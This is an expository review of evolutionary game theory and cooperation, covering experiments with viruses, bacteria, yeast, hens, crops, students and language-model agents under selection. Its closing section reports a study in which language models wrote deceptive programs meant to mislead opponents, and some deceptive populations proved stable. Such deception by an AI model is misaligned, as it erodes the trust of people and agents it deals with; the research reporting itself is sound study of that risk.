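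How groups compete also matters. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* notes that altruistic groups may prevail because they are more productive or because they win direct confrontations. In the second case, members may help each other to fight, and the groups can end up in a Hawk-Dove game where cooperation within groups increases the harm between them. Competition between groups also doesn't reward help given to outsiders. Chassang stresses that giving beer to humans slows the growth of a whole population of givers, whereas help within a group speeds up its growth.

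Biologists disagree about whether group selection differs from assortment. In the two-group example, a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability 0.68 and a defector's partner with probability 0.32, so r is the difference, 0.36. Hamilton's rule then gives cooperators an advantage of 0.36 × 3 − 1 = 0.08, the same as the difference between 1.04 and 0.96 in the table. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* treats modern group selection and Hamilton's kin selection as equivalent. It distinguishes both from the group selection theory of the 1960s, which held that cooperation evolves because cooperative groups are fitter, and neglected the advantage of selfish members within each group.

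Traulsen and Nowak questioned whether their model should be interpreted as kin selection. Critics replied that it should, since the members of a group that grows from a few founders are related. Defenders of the group perspective can accept the kin-selection calculation and still prefer to separate selection within groups from selection between them, because this shows how strong each is and whether they act in opposite directions. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, therefore turn from the mathematics to the research questions and explanations that each approach offers. Both approaches give the same prediction about whether cooperators spread, as long as they count the same births and deaths, including the deaths of whole groups.

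## Experiments with viruses, microbes, farm animals and people

The mathematics describes what happens if encounters have certain payoffs. To find out whether real encounters have those payoffs, researchers have to measure how an encounter changes the number of offspring, which is hard with large animals. It is easier with viruses and microbes, because they go through hundreds of generations in months and researchers can freeze an ancestor and later let it compete with its descendants.

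### Viruses that share a cell

Phi-6 is a virus that infects bacteria. When several infect the same cell, each can use proteins made from the others' genes. A virus might therefore gain by producing less of the shared proteins and taking more of them. Biologists call organisms that do this "cheats".

*Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* (Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the biologists Paul Turner and Lin Chao let six populations of the virus phi-6 evolve from one ancestor for 250 generations. Three populations had five viruses for every bacterium, so about 97 per cent of infected cells should have contained more than one virus. The other three had one virus for every 500 bacteria, so only about one infected cell in a thousand should have contained more than one. Viruses from the crowded populations became better at competing in shared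 cells but did poorly when they infected cells alone. Viruses from the sparse populations improved in both conditions.

Turner and Chao then estimated payoffs for H2, a virus from one of the crowded populations. They mixed it with the ancestor in five proportions, again with five viruses per bacterium. According to the line they fitted to the results, H2 left 1.99 times as many offspring as the ancestor when H2 was very rare, and 1.28 times as many when it made up nearly the whole population.

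These figures compare the two types within one population. To compare a population of H2 with a population of the ancestor, Turner and Chao infected separate bacteria with each type before mixing the infected cells, so that no cell contained both. H2 then left 0.83 times as many offspring as the ancestor. Dividing 0.83 by 1.28 gives 0.65, the payoff to an ancestral virus that shares its cell with H2.

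| Payoff to | Sharing a cell with the ancestor | Sharing a cell with H2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 1 | 0.65 |
| H2 | 1.99 | 0.83 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. H2 does better than the ancestor whichever type it shares a cell with, so it takes over, and the resulting population is 17 per cent less fit than the one it replaced.

Dennehy and Turner (2004), in *Reduced fecundity is the cost of cheating in RNA virus ϕ6*, traced this loss to H2 producing fewer offspring than the ancestor when it infects a cell alone, and to those offspring taking longer to emerge. How H2 gains in shared cells is still uncertain. Its genome may get into the newly made protein shells ahead of the other viruses' genomes, but Singhal and colleagues write that nobody has confirmed this.

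The 0.83 is more reliable than the 0.65 and the 1.99. Turner and Chao measured it directly in ten trials, with a standard error of 0.05, but the other two depend on extending the fitted line to populations with almost none of one type. The table also represents infection as an encounter between two viruses, although there were five viruses for every bacterium. *Collective action in an RNA virus* (2008) uses the same data in a model without this assumption or the strict division into cooperators and defectors.

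Taken literally, the table implies that H2 would at first raise the mean payoff, because a mixed pair earns 2.64 in total and two ancestral viruses earn only 2. The mean would peak at 1.13 when H2 makes up about 40 per cent of the population and fall below 1 once H2 passes 79 per cent. This early rise may be an artefact of describing the infection in pairs. The final loss doesn't depend on that description, because it was measured directly.

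In the sparse populations, nearly every virus shared its cell only with its own offspring, so assortment was close to complete, and a virus could spread only by getting more offspring out of each cell. Evolving in sparse conditions can also change the game to one in which cooperators and cheats coexist. In *Escape from Prisoner's Dilemma in RNA phage Phi6*, viruses that had evolved without sharing cells competed against cheats that would eliminate their ancestor, and the measured payoffs predicted that the two types would coexist.

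### Cheating to the point of extinction

A population of H2 is less fit than its ancestor but survives, whereas cheats in the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* can destroy the population they invade. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. A small minority become spores that can survive starvation, and the rest die or remain ordinary cells. The cells must exchange signals to do this. Some mutants form few spores on their own but proportionally more than the cooperators when the two are mixed.

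*Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* reports that such cheats have repeatedly spread in laboratory populations and that some of these populations crashed or died out. The replicator equation can't describe an extinction because it tracks only each strategy's share of the population.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that a million cells starve, half of them cooperators, and that the survivors grow back to a million before the next famine. If x is the share of cooperators, each cooperator has a chance of x/100 of becoming a spore, and each cheat has twice that chance. The ratio of cooperators to cheats then halves with every famine. The first famine leaves 7,500 spores. When the eighth begins, one cell in 129 is a cooperator, and on average the cooperators leave fewer than one spore while the cheats leave about 150. If no cooperator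 survives, the cheats grow back to a million cells, and none of them can form a spore in the ninth famine.

Cheats do better than cooperators in every famine, including the one that eliminates the last cooperators, so selection can't prevent the extinction.

Populations can also collapse without cheats of this kind. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, collected nine natural spore-forming strains from distant places and starved them in every pair. In most pairs, each strain harmed the other and the total number of spores fell, sometimes to zero. This loss is closer to the injuries in Hawk-Dove than to the missing help in the donation game.

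Extinction isn't inevitable, since cooperators can evolve too. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes an experiment in which continued exploitation by cheats led to a strain of cooperators that suppressed the cheats, probably with an inhibitory substance. This can only happen if the right mutation appears before the cooperators die out.

### Yeast and shared sugar

Baker's yeast prefers simple sugars such as glucose, but it can live on sucrose (table sugar) by making invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose just outside the cell. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, the cell that made the enzyme captures only about 1 per cent of these simple sugars, and the rest drift away to other cells.

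Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009), in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, created a cheat by deleting the invertase gene. Their producer strain had the gene but couldn't make histidine, which cells need to grow. As *Bottom-Up Approaches to Synthetic Cooperation in Microbial Communities* explains, this let the researchers tune the producers' fitness relative to the cheats. In most conditions, each strain did better when rare, as Hawks and Doves do, and the population settled into a mixture.

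It may seem surprising that keeping 1 per cent of the sugar is enough to save the producers. Gore and colleagues explained it with a model in which growth is not proportional to the amount of sugar. A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose that a cell's growth is the square root of the sugar it receives, that invertase reduces a producer's growth by 0.01, and that f is the share of producers. The payoffs are:

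Producer: √(0.01 + 0.99f) − 0.01

Cheat: √(0.99f)

If everyone cheats, growth is 0, but a single producer grows at 0.09 because the 1 per cent of its sugar that it keeps greatly helps a starving cell. If everyone produces, growth is 0.99, but a single cheat grows at 0.995 because the sugar it would have kept makes little difference. The two types do equally well when a quarter of the cells are producers. Everyone then grows at 0.495, half the rate of a population of producers, so this stable mixture is inefficient in the same way as the one in Hawk-Dove.

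If growth were proportional to sugar, the sugar a producer keeps would always add 0.01 to its growth. Producers would then take over if making invertase reduced their growth by less than 0.01, and die out if it reduced it by more. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* notes that in the yeast system cheats can win, producers can win, or the two can coexist, depending on how much making invertase reduces growth and how much of the sugar the producers capture. In the square-root example, producers would take over if they kept 2 per cent of the sugar instead of 1. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* reports an effect in this direction.

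Ordinary yeast has a more flexible strategy than either laboratory strain. It makes less invertase when glucose is plentiful, so according to Gore and colleagues it cooperates only when it competes with cheats. Gore also reported, in the talk abstract *Games microbes play*, that spatial structure always helped the producers in these experiments, contrary to a theoretical prediction for Snowdrift games. In a structured population, more of a producer's sugar goes to other producers.

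### When a mixture grows best

MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found a case in which yeast grew best with some cheats in the population.

They first checked that making invertase counts as cooperation, meaning that it puts the cell that makes it at a disadvantage but helps the population. To measure the disadvantage, they grew producers and non-producers with little glucose and no sucrose, so that producers made the enzyme but got no benefit from it. Non-producers had a 4 per cent advantage. On sucrose, however, a population of producers doubled 0.56 times an hour at its fastest, compared with 0.46 times for a population of non-producers. At those rates, the producers would be one doubling ahead after ten hours.

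The researchers put both types on plates with a limited amount of sucrose and counted the cells after the sugar had run out. The largest populations were mixtures. MacLean and colleagues built a model of yeast metabolism that reproduced this result and offered two reasons for it. First, yeast grows less per molecule of sugar when sugar is plentiful, and a population with many producers releases glucose quickly. Second, cells adjust their invertase production to the glucose around them, not to the remaining sucrose, so they may make more than the population needs. The simple Snowdrift game leaves out both effects because it assumes a fixed benefit and a fixed amount of work.

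Selection does not lead to the mixture that grows best. MacLean and colleagues estimated from the relative growth of the two types of yeast that selection would lead to 38 per cent producers when the cells were well mixed and 46 per cent when they were poorly mixed. Their model predicts that the population would grow better at the stable mix than if all its cells were producers, but less well than at the best mix. A population with cheats is therefore not necessarily worse off than one made up entirely of cooperators. Selection also misses the best mix in Dawkins's version of Hawk-Dove, but there it leaves everyone worse off than in a population of Doves.

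Gore raised a doubt about this result in The Scientist's *Cheating yeast help group*. If the two types grow at different rates, their proportions keep changing, so it matters where the population ends up as well as how well it does now. MacLean and colleagues' estimate of the stable mixture partly answers this, but the claim that this mixture grows more than a population of pure producers rests on their model.

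Whether a mixed population does better also depends on what one measures. Gore and his colleague Alvaro Sanchez found that a mixed yeast population withstands a sudden shock less well than one of producers alone, according to Technology Networks' *Cheaters Lessen Colony Survival Under Stress in Yeast Experiment*. A population that grows most on its sugar may therefore be more likely to collapse when conditions change.

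### Hens chosen by the cage

In the experiments so far, researchers let individuals reproduce at different rates and observed the outcome. A breeder can instead choose which animals reproduce based on how a whole group performs.

Hens that share a cage can injure and kill each other, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. A breeder who chooses the individual hens that lay the most eggs may make this worse, because a hen can outlay her cage-mates partly by keeping them from food or hurting them. The breeder counts the eggs she lays but not the eggs she prevents the others from laying.

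Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, removed this advantage. Starting in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, he housed the daughters of each cockerel together in a cage and kept or rejected each family as a whole, so an aggressive hen lowered her own family's chance of being chosen. The table compares the second and sixth generations of the selected line over a year.

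| Measure | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total egg mass per hen housed | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Most of the extra eggs came from better survival. If survival had improved but the rate of laying had stayed at 0.52 a day, each hen housed would have laid about 181 eggs. If only the rate of laying had improved, each would have laid about 115. Most of the change in survival came by the third generation, while the rate of laying continued to rise by 4 per cent per generation, and the eggs didn't get heavier.

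Muir also kept an unselected line in single-bird cages, where 9.1 per cent of the hens died in the sixth generation. Selected hens in shared cages therefore died at about the same rate as unselected hens housed alone. Muir suggested that beak trimming might no longer be necessary.

This control shows how low mortality can be when a hen has no cage-mates. It doesn't show how many unselected hens would have died in shared cages in the same year, so changes in housing or care could account for some of the improvement, though they would have to be large to explain a fall in mortality from 68 to 8.8 per cent. The experiment also had no line selected for individual egg output, so it couldn't directly test whether that kind of selection makes hens more aggressive.

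Because the hens in a cage were sisters or half-sisters, supporters of kin selection and of group selection can both claim the result.

### Height and roots in crops

Crop plants face a similar problem. A plant that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light and shades them, but its stem uses material that could have gone into grain. Suppose the extra light adds 3 units to a plant's yield, the shade takes 3 from its neighbour's, and the taller stem takes 1 from its own. Each plant then does better by growing taller, whatever its neighbour does. If both grow taller, neither gets more light and each loses 1 unit, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Extra roots can have the same effect if they mainly take water and nutrients from the neighbouring plant.

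A breeder who sows many types of plant together and saves seed from the plants that did best tends to favour strong competitors. If the breeder instead gives each type its own plot and compares the harvests of whole plots, a plant that takes from its neighbours takes from copies of itself, so types that waste less on competition yield more. Breeders have selected shorter cereals, which yield more partly because they compete less for light and partly because their stems are less likely to fall over under the weight of the grain.

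Hens, crops and the virus phi-6 can each evolve differently when the unit of selection changes. The comparison is cleanest for phi-6, because all six populations had the same ancestor and the researchers followed both treatments. The host cell corresponds to the hens' cage. Selection improved the output of the whole cell when its occupants were nearly always one virus's offspring, but it favoured viruses that took the most from the others when unrelated viruses shared the cell.

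### People who learn to play Hawk-Dove

Experiments with people test learning instead of inheritance, since the participants can switch to whatever earns more.

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, ran eight sessions with students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, usually twelve at a time. In each two-minute period, the students could switch between two actions as often as they liked, and their earnings accumulated continuously. The screen called the actions A and B. The payoffs were those of Hawk-Dove with V = 12 and C = 18, plus 3 in every case so that nobody had negative earnings:

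| Payoff to | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0 | 15 |
| Dove | 3 | 9 |

In half the periods, each student played against all the others at once. The theory predicts that two thirds of them will play Hawk and that everyone will earn 5, compared with 9 if all played Dove. The average share of Hawks started near one half, because the computer chose the first actions at random, and reached about two thirds within seconds. By the end of a period, students were earning an estimated 55 per cent of the possible total, almost exactly the predicted 5/9.

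The students had a strong common interest in playing Dove but did not play it more than predicted. Oprea and colleagues therefore found no sign that altruism or fear of risk made them play Hawk less often. At any moment only about 60 per cent of the students were using the action that earned more, but the others lost little because the two actions paid almost the same. Many students tended to stick to one action instead of mixing, so the population resembled a mix of pure Hawks and pure Doves.

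In the other periods, the researchers divided the students into two groups and matched each student only with members of the other group. They did not tell the students which arrangement was in force. With two groups, the mixture in which two thirds of each group play Hawk is unstable. If slightly more than two thirds of one group play Hawk, members of the other group do better as Doves, which makes Hawk more attractive to the first group. In theory, one group ends up all Hawks, who earn 15 each, and the other all Doves, who earn 3 each, so nobody fights and the average payoff is 9.

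The students moved most of the way there in two minutes. The share of Hawks in the two groups came to differ by about 60 percentage points, and total earnings rose to 77 per cent of the maximum and were still increasing. As with ownership, an arbitrary difference between the players reduced fighting but left one group worse off, since the Doves' predicted payoff is 3, compared with 5 in the mixture. At the start of these periods, the students played Hawk more often than the theory can easily explain. Oprea and colleagues suggest that they may have been carrying on vendettas, which faded as the losses added up.

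### The Prisoner's Dilemma at different speeds

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, used the same software to study the Prisoner's Dilemma. Students played in pairs for 60-second periods, usually 32 of them, and got a new partner after each one. Two cooperators earned 10 points each over a full period. A defector earned x against a cooperator, who got nothing, and two defectors earned y each. In one version, students could change their action at any time and immediately saw their partner's changes. In another, the period had eight steps, and students learned their partner's choice only at the end of each step. In a third, they made a single decision.

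The table shows the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation, after twelve periods of practice.

| x | y | Continuous | Eight steps | One decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

When the students made a single decision, they ended up in the inefficient outcome the theory predicts. When they could respond immediately, they avoided it almost entirely, although they knew when the period would end. By the usual backward reasoning, knowing this should have ruled out cooperation from the start. Most pairs who didn't begin by cooperating did so within three seconds. When one player later defected, the other typically followed after about 0.6 seconds. If a defection happened before the last ten seconds, the defector usually returned to cooperation first. In the final seconds,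 cooperation broke down in most pairs.

Quick responses work because they make defection nearly worthless. Friedman and Oprea consider a player who cooperates until the partner defects and then defects too. Let τ be the reaction time as a share of the period. Compared with the best possible timing, this player misses the chance to earn x − 10 more than a cooperator for a time τ, and earns nothing instead of y for a time τ after the partner's defection. The total loss is at most

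(x + y − 10)τ

When x is 18 and y is 8, this loss is 0.16 points if τ is 0.01, roughly its value for students in continuous time. With eight steps, τ is 1/8 and the loss is 2 points, a fifth of the payoff from full cooperation. Defecting much too early loses more, because the player then earns y instead of 10 for the rest of the period. Never defecting first is therefore almost the best choice when reactions are fast, though it is never the best reply to a partner who will defect at a known time.

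Friedman and Oprea worked out this explanation after seeing the first results, so they ran further sessions with between two and 60 steps per period. As they had predicted, cooperation rose almost in proportion as the steps became shorter. It was close to zero with two steps and nearly as common with 60 as in continuous time. Their equations also allow many other outcomes, and they chose which one to test by assuming that players start by cooperating.

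This kind of learning differs from inheritance because a student who is exploited can respond within the same encounter and will play again in the next period. A phi-6 virus can't change its strategy when it shares a cell with H2, and its population can change only if another type leaves more offspring. The students' success shows that people can learn to cooperate when they can respond to each other quickly, but it gives no reason to expect selection on fixed strategies to produce cooperation.

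### Payoffs that nobody assigned

In the experiments with people, the researchers chose the payoffs and paid them in money. The students' behaviour shows how people respond to a Prisoner's Dilemma or Hawk-Dove game, but not how often they face such games outside the laboratory. Turner and Chao set the number of phi-6 viruses per bacterium, but the payoffs resulted from how the viruses reproduced and turned out to form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Researchers can derive the consequences of a table of payoffs mathematically, but they need measurements of this kind to establish that an organism has those payoffs.

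The laboratory conditions may still be unusual. Five viruses per bacterium is a high ratio, and Gore and colleagues engineered their cheating yeast. But MacLean and colleagues report that about 10 per cent of wild yeast strains make no invertase. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* also reports exploitation between natural strains of *Myxococcus*, including strains that form plenty of spores on their own.

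## Language-model strategies copied according to their payoff

Large language models can take part in experiments on selection either by choosing each move themselves or by writing a strategy in advance that a program then follows. Researchers have the agents play each other, total each one's payoff, and let the more successful ones spread. As in the experiments with people, the researchers set the payoffs, so the results show only which strategies models produce and which of those would survive selection.

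Some of these studies use the replicator equation, which describes a very large population. Others simulate a finite one. In a Moran process, one agent at a time leaves a copy of itself, with a probability proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. Without mutation, such a population ends up with a single type. Under the Fermi rule, a form of imitation, each agent picks another at random and copies it with probability

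1/(1 + e^(−β(π′ − π)))

where π is the agent's own payoff and π′ is the other agent's. If the two payoffs are equal, the agent copies the other half the time. The number β is the strength of selection: the larger it is, the more a difference in payoff matters.

### Groups of four and groups of 64

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked small models from three companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for three games. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into code. Half the prompts asked for a "Collective" attitude, with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half for a "Selfish" one, with words such as "opportunistic". The researchers collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, 9,216 in all.

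Each game lasts 20 rounds. Players see how many others cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones, and they can't communicate.

- In the public goods game, each player keeps 1 or pays it into a pot, which the game doubles and divides equally. Everyone earns 2 per round if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. Players who don't contribute keep an extra 1.
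- In the common resource game, players take either a single or a double share of a stock that regrows. The stock stays full if everyone takes a single share. If everyone takes a double share of a full stock, nothing remains to regrow.

The models followed their instructions, though to different degrees. The researchers ran each strategy through every possible history of a seven-round game with three opponents. In the public goods game, the Collective strategies of Claude and GPT contributed about two thirds of the time, and those of Gemini did so 39 per cent of the time. The Selfish strategies contributed 8 to 14 per cent of the time.

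To add selection, the researchers simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, the users' agents played in randomly formed groups. Each user then compared payoffs with another user and copied that user's model and attitude with a probability given by the Fermi rule (β = 1). A user who switched received a new strategy from the set for that model and attitude, because people may tell each other which assistant they use and how they instruct it but rarely know its exact strategy. Occasional mutations changed a user's model or attitude at random.

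The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations across 100 runs. Welfare efficiency is 0 at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100 per cent at the highest.

| Game | Group size | Welfare efficiency | Users with a Collective attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 65% | 40% |
| Public goods | 64 | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 57% | 18% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 23% | 9% |
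| Common resource | 4 | 91% | 56% |
| Common resource | 64 | 15% | 19% |

In the public goods game, efficiency equals the share of players who contribute, so agents in large groups earned an average of 1.04 per round out of a possible 2. In the common resource game, they earned about 10 over the 20 rounds, out of a possible 42.

In the collective risk game, the evolved population's efficiency of 23 per cent was slightly below the 24 per cent that a group of 64 would reach if nobody contributed. A group with no contributions scores above zero because the lowest total arises when contributions fall just one short of the threshold and are wasted.

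When groups were large, Selfish strategies written by GPT made up 65 per cent of the population in the public goods game and 80 per cent in the collective risk game. Willis and colleagues also tested each model's strategies separately, and public goods groups with a majority of GPT's Selfish strategies earned close to the minimum possible payoff. Selection therefore favoured the strategies that earned the least when they played each other, as it does in the donation game.

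A Selfish instruction doesn't always produce this outcome. With stronger selection (β = 4), Gemini's Selfish strategies made up 87 per cent of the population in the common resource game with groups of four. Efficiency was still 94 per cent, because in small groups these strategies leave enough of the stock for it to regrow.

### Why large groups do worse

A player who contributes 1 to the public good gets back 2/n in a group of n, which is 1/2 in a group of four and 1/32 in a group of 64. In a single round, contributing therefore lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 in the small group and by 0.97 in the large one.

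Since contributing is a loss in both cases, players in groups of four most likely cooperate because the others respond to what they do. Gemini's Collective strategies resembled the rule of contributing in the first round, and afterwards only if all three others did so in the previous round. Four players with this rule earn 40 each over 20 rounds. If a player who never contributes replaces one of them, that player earns 2.5 in the first round, but then the others stop contributing and it earns 1 per round, for a total of 21.5.

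The Collective strategies of Claude and GPT were closer to a rule that requires only one other contributor. Three players with that rule keep each other contributing, so a fourth player who defects earns 2.5 in every round, or 50 in total. A rule this lenient lets defectors spread even in a group of four.

In a group of 64, a strict rule of contributing only when all 63 others do also fails, because a single defector ends cooperation for everyone and a randomly formed group of that size almost always contains one. If players instead tolerate a few defectors, each defector can hold back without changing anyone else's behaviour.

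The common resource game shows a similar effect of group size. Suppose one player always takes a double share while the others always take a single share. In a group of four, the stock shrinks by 16 per cent after the first round and continues to fall, so the greedy player earns 46 over the whole game, compared with 40 for taking a single share. In a group of 64, one player barely affects the stock, so the greedy player earns 79.

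In the collective risk game, a contribution makes a difference only if the group would otherwise be one contributor short. Collective strategies contributed too often, so a player who did not contribute when enough others did earned more without harming anyone. This helps to explain why groups of four reached 57 per cent efficiency although only 18 per cent of users had a Collective attitude.

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection allowed cooperation to survive in the public goods and common resource games with groups of four. Groups made up entirely of Collective agents do well, which favours the Collective attitude. If half the users have this attitude, on average one in 16 random groups of four is entirely Collective, while a random group of 64 almost never is.

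This explanation depends on the responses described above, because in randomly formed groups Collective and Selfish agents are equally likely to meet Collective partners. Being in an all-Collective group gives an agent an advantage only if the others would have cooperated less with a Selfish agent in its place. Luck in group assignment seems to matter little. When each agent played 16 games per generation instead of four, which averages out lucky and unlucky groups, efficiency in groups of four was almost unchanged, at 63, 57 and 90 per cent.

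The experiment doesn't separate the two effects of group size in the public goods game. Because the pot always doubles, a larger group reduces both a contributor's own return and its influence on the others. Comparing groups of four at the current multiplier of 2 with groups of 64 at a multiplier of 32 would show how much of the collapse comes from lost influence, because the return would be one half in both. With some shared goods, one person's contribution does benefit each member as much in a large group as in a small one.

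Selection was mild in the main experiment. Payoffs ran from 0 to 1, so with β = 1 a user copied someone who had earned 0.1 more only 52 per cent of the time. Changing β altered the numbers but not the contrast between group sizes:

| Game | Group size | Efficiency, β = 0.25 | Efficiency, β = 1 | Efficiency, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 71% | 65% | 49% |
| Public goods | 64 | 19% | 4% | 1% |
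| Collective risk | 4 | 67% | 57% | 56% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 26% | 23% | 24% |
| Common resource | 4 | 83% | 91% | 94% |
| Common resource | 64 | 24% | 15% | 8% |

Willis and colleagues list several limitations. Their games offer only two actions, the players are anonymous and cannot communicate, and nobody rewrites a strategy during a game. The simulated users care only about payoff and can switch freely, while real users may be loyal to a brand or find switching costly. The researchers therefore present the results as a sign of risk rather than a prediction of what will happen when companies deploy such agents.

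Users copy each other's model and attitude, then draw a random strategy from the corresponding set of 512, so an unusually good strategy can't spread by itself. Selection acts on the average performance of each set, and no new strategies appear after the start.

### Pairs that meet a thousand times

Experiments with two-player games have had more favourable results. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma matches of 1,000 rounds each. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing.

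The models wrote strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude under three styles of prompt. One described the game directly, one asked the model to criticise and improve its first answer, and one disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. This gave twelve combinations of model and prompt. Each combination went through 500 runs of a Moran process, which started with four agents of each attitude and ended when one attitude had taken over.

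The cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the twelve combinations, and the neutral one in the other two. The first version of the paper reported only nine such cooperative combinations, but two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sets had 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75. After Zúñiga Bolívar generated the full sets, one more combination favoured cooperation.

The average payoff depends less on the exact count than on how often the aggressive attitude took over, because neutral strategies usually behave much like cooperative ones. With the direct prompt, neutral and cooperative strategies cooperated with each other at least 94 per cent of the time. The aggressive attitude took over in 2 to 27 per cent of runs, depending on the combination, compared with 33 per cent if payoffs had made no difference.

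The payoffs per round for GPT-5.4 Mini, with the direct prompt, show why aggression did so badly:

| Payoff to | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| Cooperative | 1.07 | 3.00 |

Like Tit for Tat, these cooperative strategies soon stop helping a partner who defects. An aggressor can exploit them only briefly, which adds little to its average payoff over a match of 1,000 rounds. Cooperative agents did better than aggressive ones against both types of opponent, so they could spread even from a small minority.

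Mistakes weakened this advantage. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping, aggression took over in 14 to 40 per cent of runs, more often than without mistakes in all twelve combinations. Zúñiga Bolívar also started populations with eight aggressive agents out of twelve, which would take over in 67 per cent of runs by chance alone. They took over less often than that in every combination without mistakes, but in 65 per cent of runs on average with them, so payoffs no longer gave cooperators much protection.

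*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from four Chinese laboratories. In the first study, each company's own model had turned its strategies into code, so poor coding could look like a difference in attitude. The follow-up avoided this problem by using GPT-5.4 Mini to code the strategies from all four laboratories' models.

The cooperative attitude now won most often in six of twelve combinations and the neutral one in the other six. When DeepSeek V4 recoded about a tenth of the strategies, the cooperative count rose to nine. The only changes were between cooperative and neutral, which had been nearly tied in many combinations, so the lower count is weak evidence that the Chinese models are less cooperative. *Not a Monolith* also compares its count with the first study's uncorrected count of nine. As in that study, aggression never won most often when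 all three attitudes started out equally common and players made no mistakes.

The laboratories differed more clearly in their resistance to aggression. When eight of the twelve agents were aggressive at the start, aggression took over in 17 per cent of runs with Kimi K2.5 and the direct prompt, but in 70 per cent with GLM-5.1 and the disguised game. However, each model wrote only one set of strategies per prompt, so a new set might give somewhat different results.

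### When the next round is unlikely

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, let models choose each move during play instead of writing a strategy beforehand. Their main tournaments began with 24 agents, two of each type. Ten types were fixed strategies such as Tit for Tat, and the other two were models from Google and OpenAI. After each of five phases, the researchers multiplied the number of agents of each type by the square of that type's score relative to the average, then rounded the results and adjusted them to total 24.

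They also varied the chance that a match would end after each round, and told the models what it was. The table shows how often the two more advanced models cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

At 10 and 25 per cent, both models survived. At 75 per cent, GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase. Gemini grew from two agents to 16, and the other eight agents played Suspicious Tit for Tat, which also starts by defecting. Almost all the agents in this final population defected, so they earned close to 1 per round instead of the 3 they could have earned by cooperating.

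The payoffs explain the change. Compared with cooperating throughout, a player who defects against a partner that never forgives gains 2 in the first round and loses 2 in every later one. Defection therefore gives a higher expected total when fewer than one further round is expected, meaning the chance of ending after each round exceeds one half. Gemini's choice helped it survive but left the population it came to dominate worse off.

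Each tournament ran only once, with few agents and random match lengths, so small differences between the survivors mean little. The extinction at 75 per cent is easier to trust because it agrees with theory and because the two models behaved so differently.

Reputation can partly replace repeated meetings with the same partner. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), an earlier experiment, used a donor game in which players can consider how a partner has treated others. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more cooperative in that experiment than Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was more cooperative than GPT-4o. In the newer Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, OpenAI's model was the most cooperative, so a ranking of companies can change with the models and the game.

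When models write new strategies for each generation, cooperation can rise even if selection doesn't favour it, because the models may tend to write cooperative strategies, a form of biased mutation. A control in which survivors are picked at random would show how much cooperation rises without selection. Willis and colleagues limited this problem by fixing all strategies at the start and drawing mutations evenly from the models and attitudes.

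### Honest and deceptive programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested which programs selection favours in open-source games, where programs can read each other's code. Kimi K2 wrote the programs for three types of agent. Honest agents were told to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, deceptive agents were told to mislead opponents where this helped, and the third type was told only to maximise its payoff. Each pair of agents played ten matches. After each match, the agents could read their opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. The researchers then put the average payoffs into the replicator equation.

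In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an honest population and a deceptive one were both stable, so the starting mix determined which type took over. The honest population is probably better off. All three types generally earned most against honest partners, so deceptive agents should earn more among honest agents than among themselves. In an honest population, honest agents must earn at least as much as deceptive ones would, or deceptive agents could invade. The game between these two types therefore resembles a Stag Hunt.

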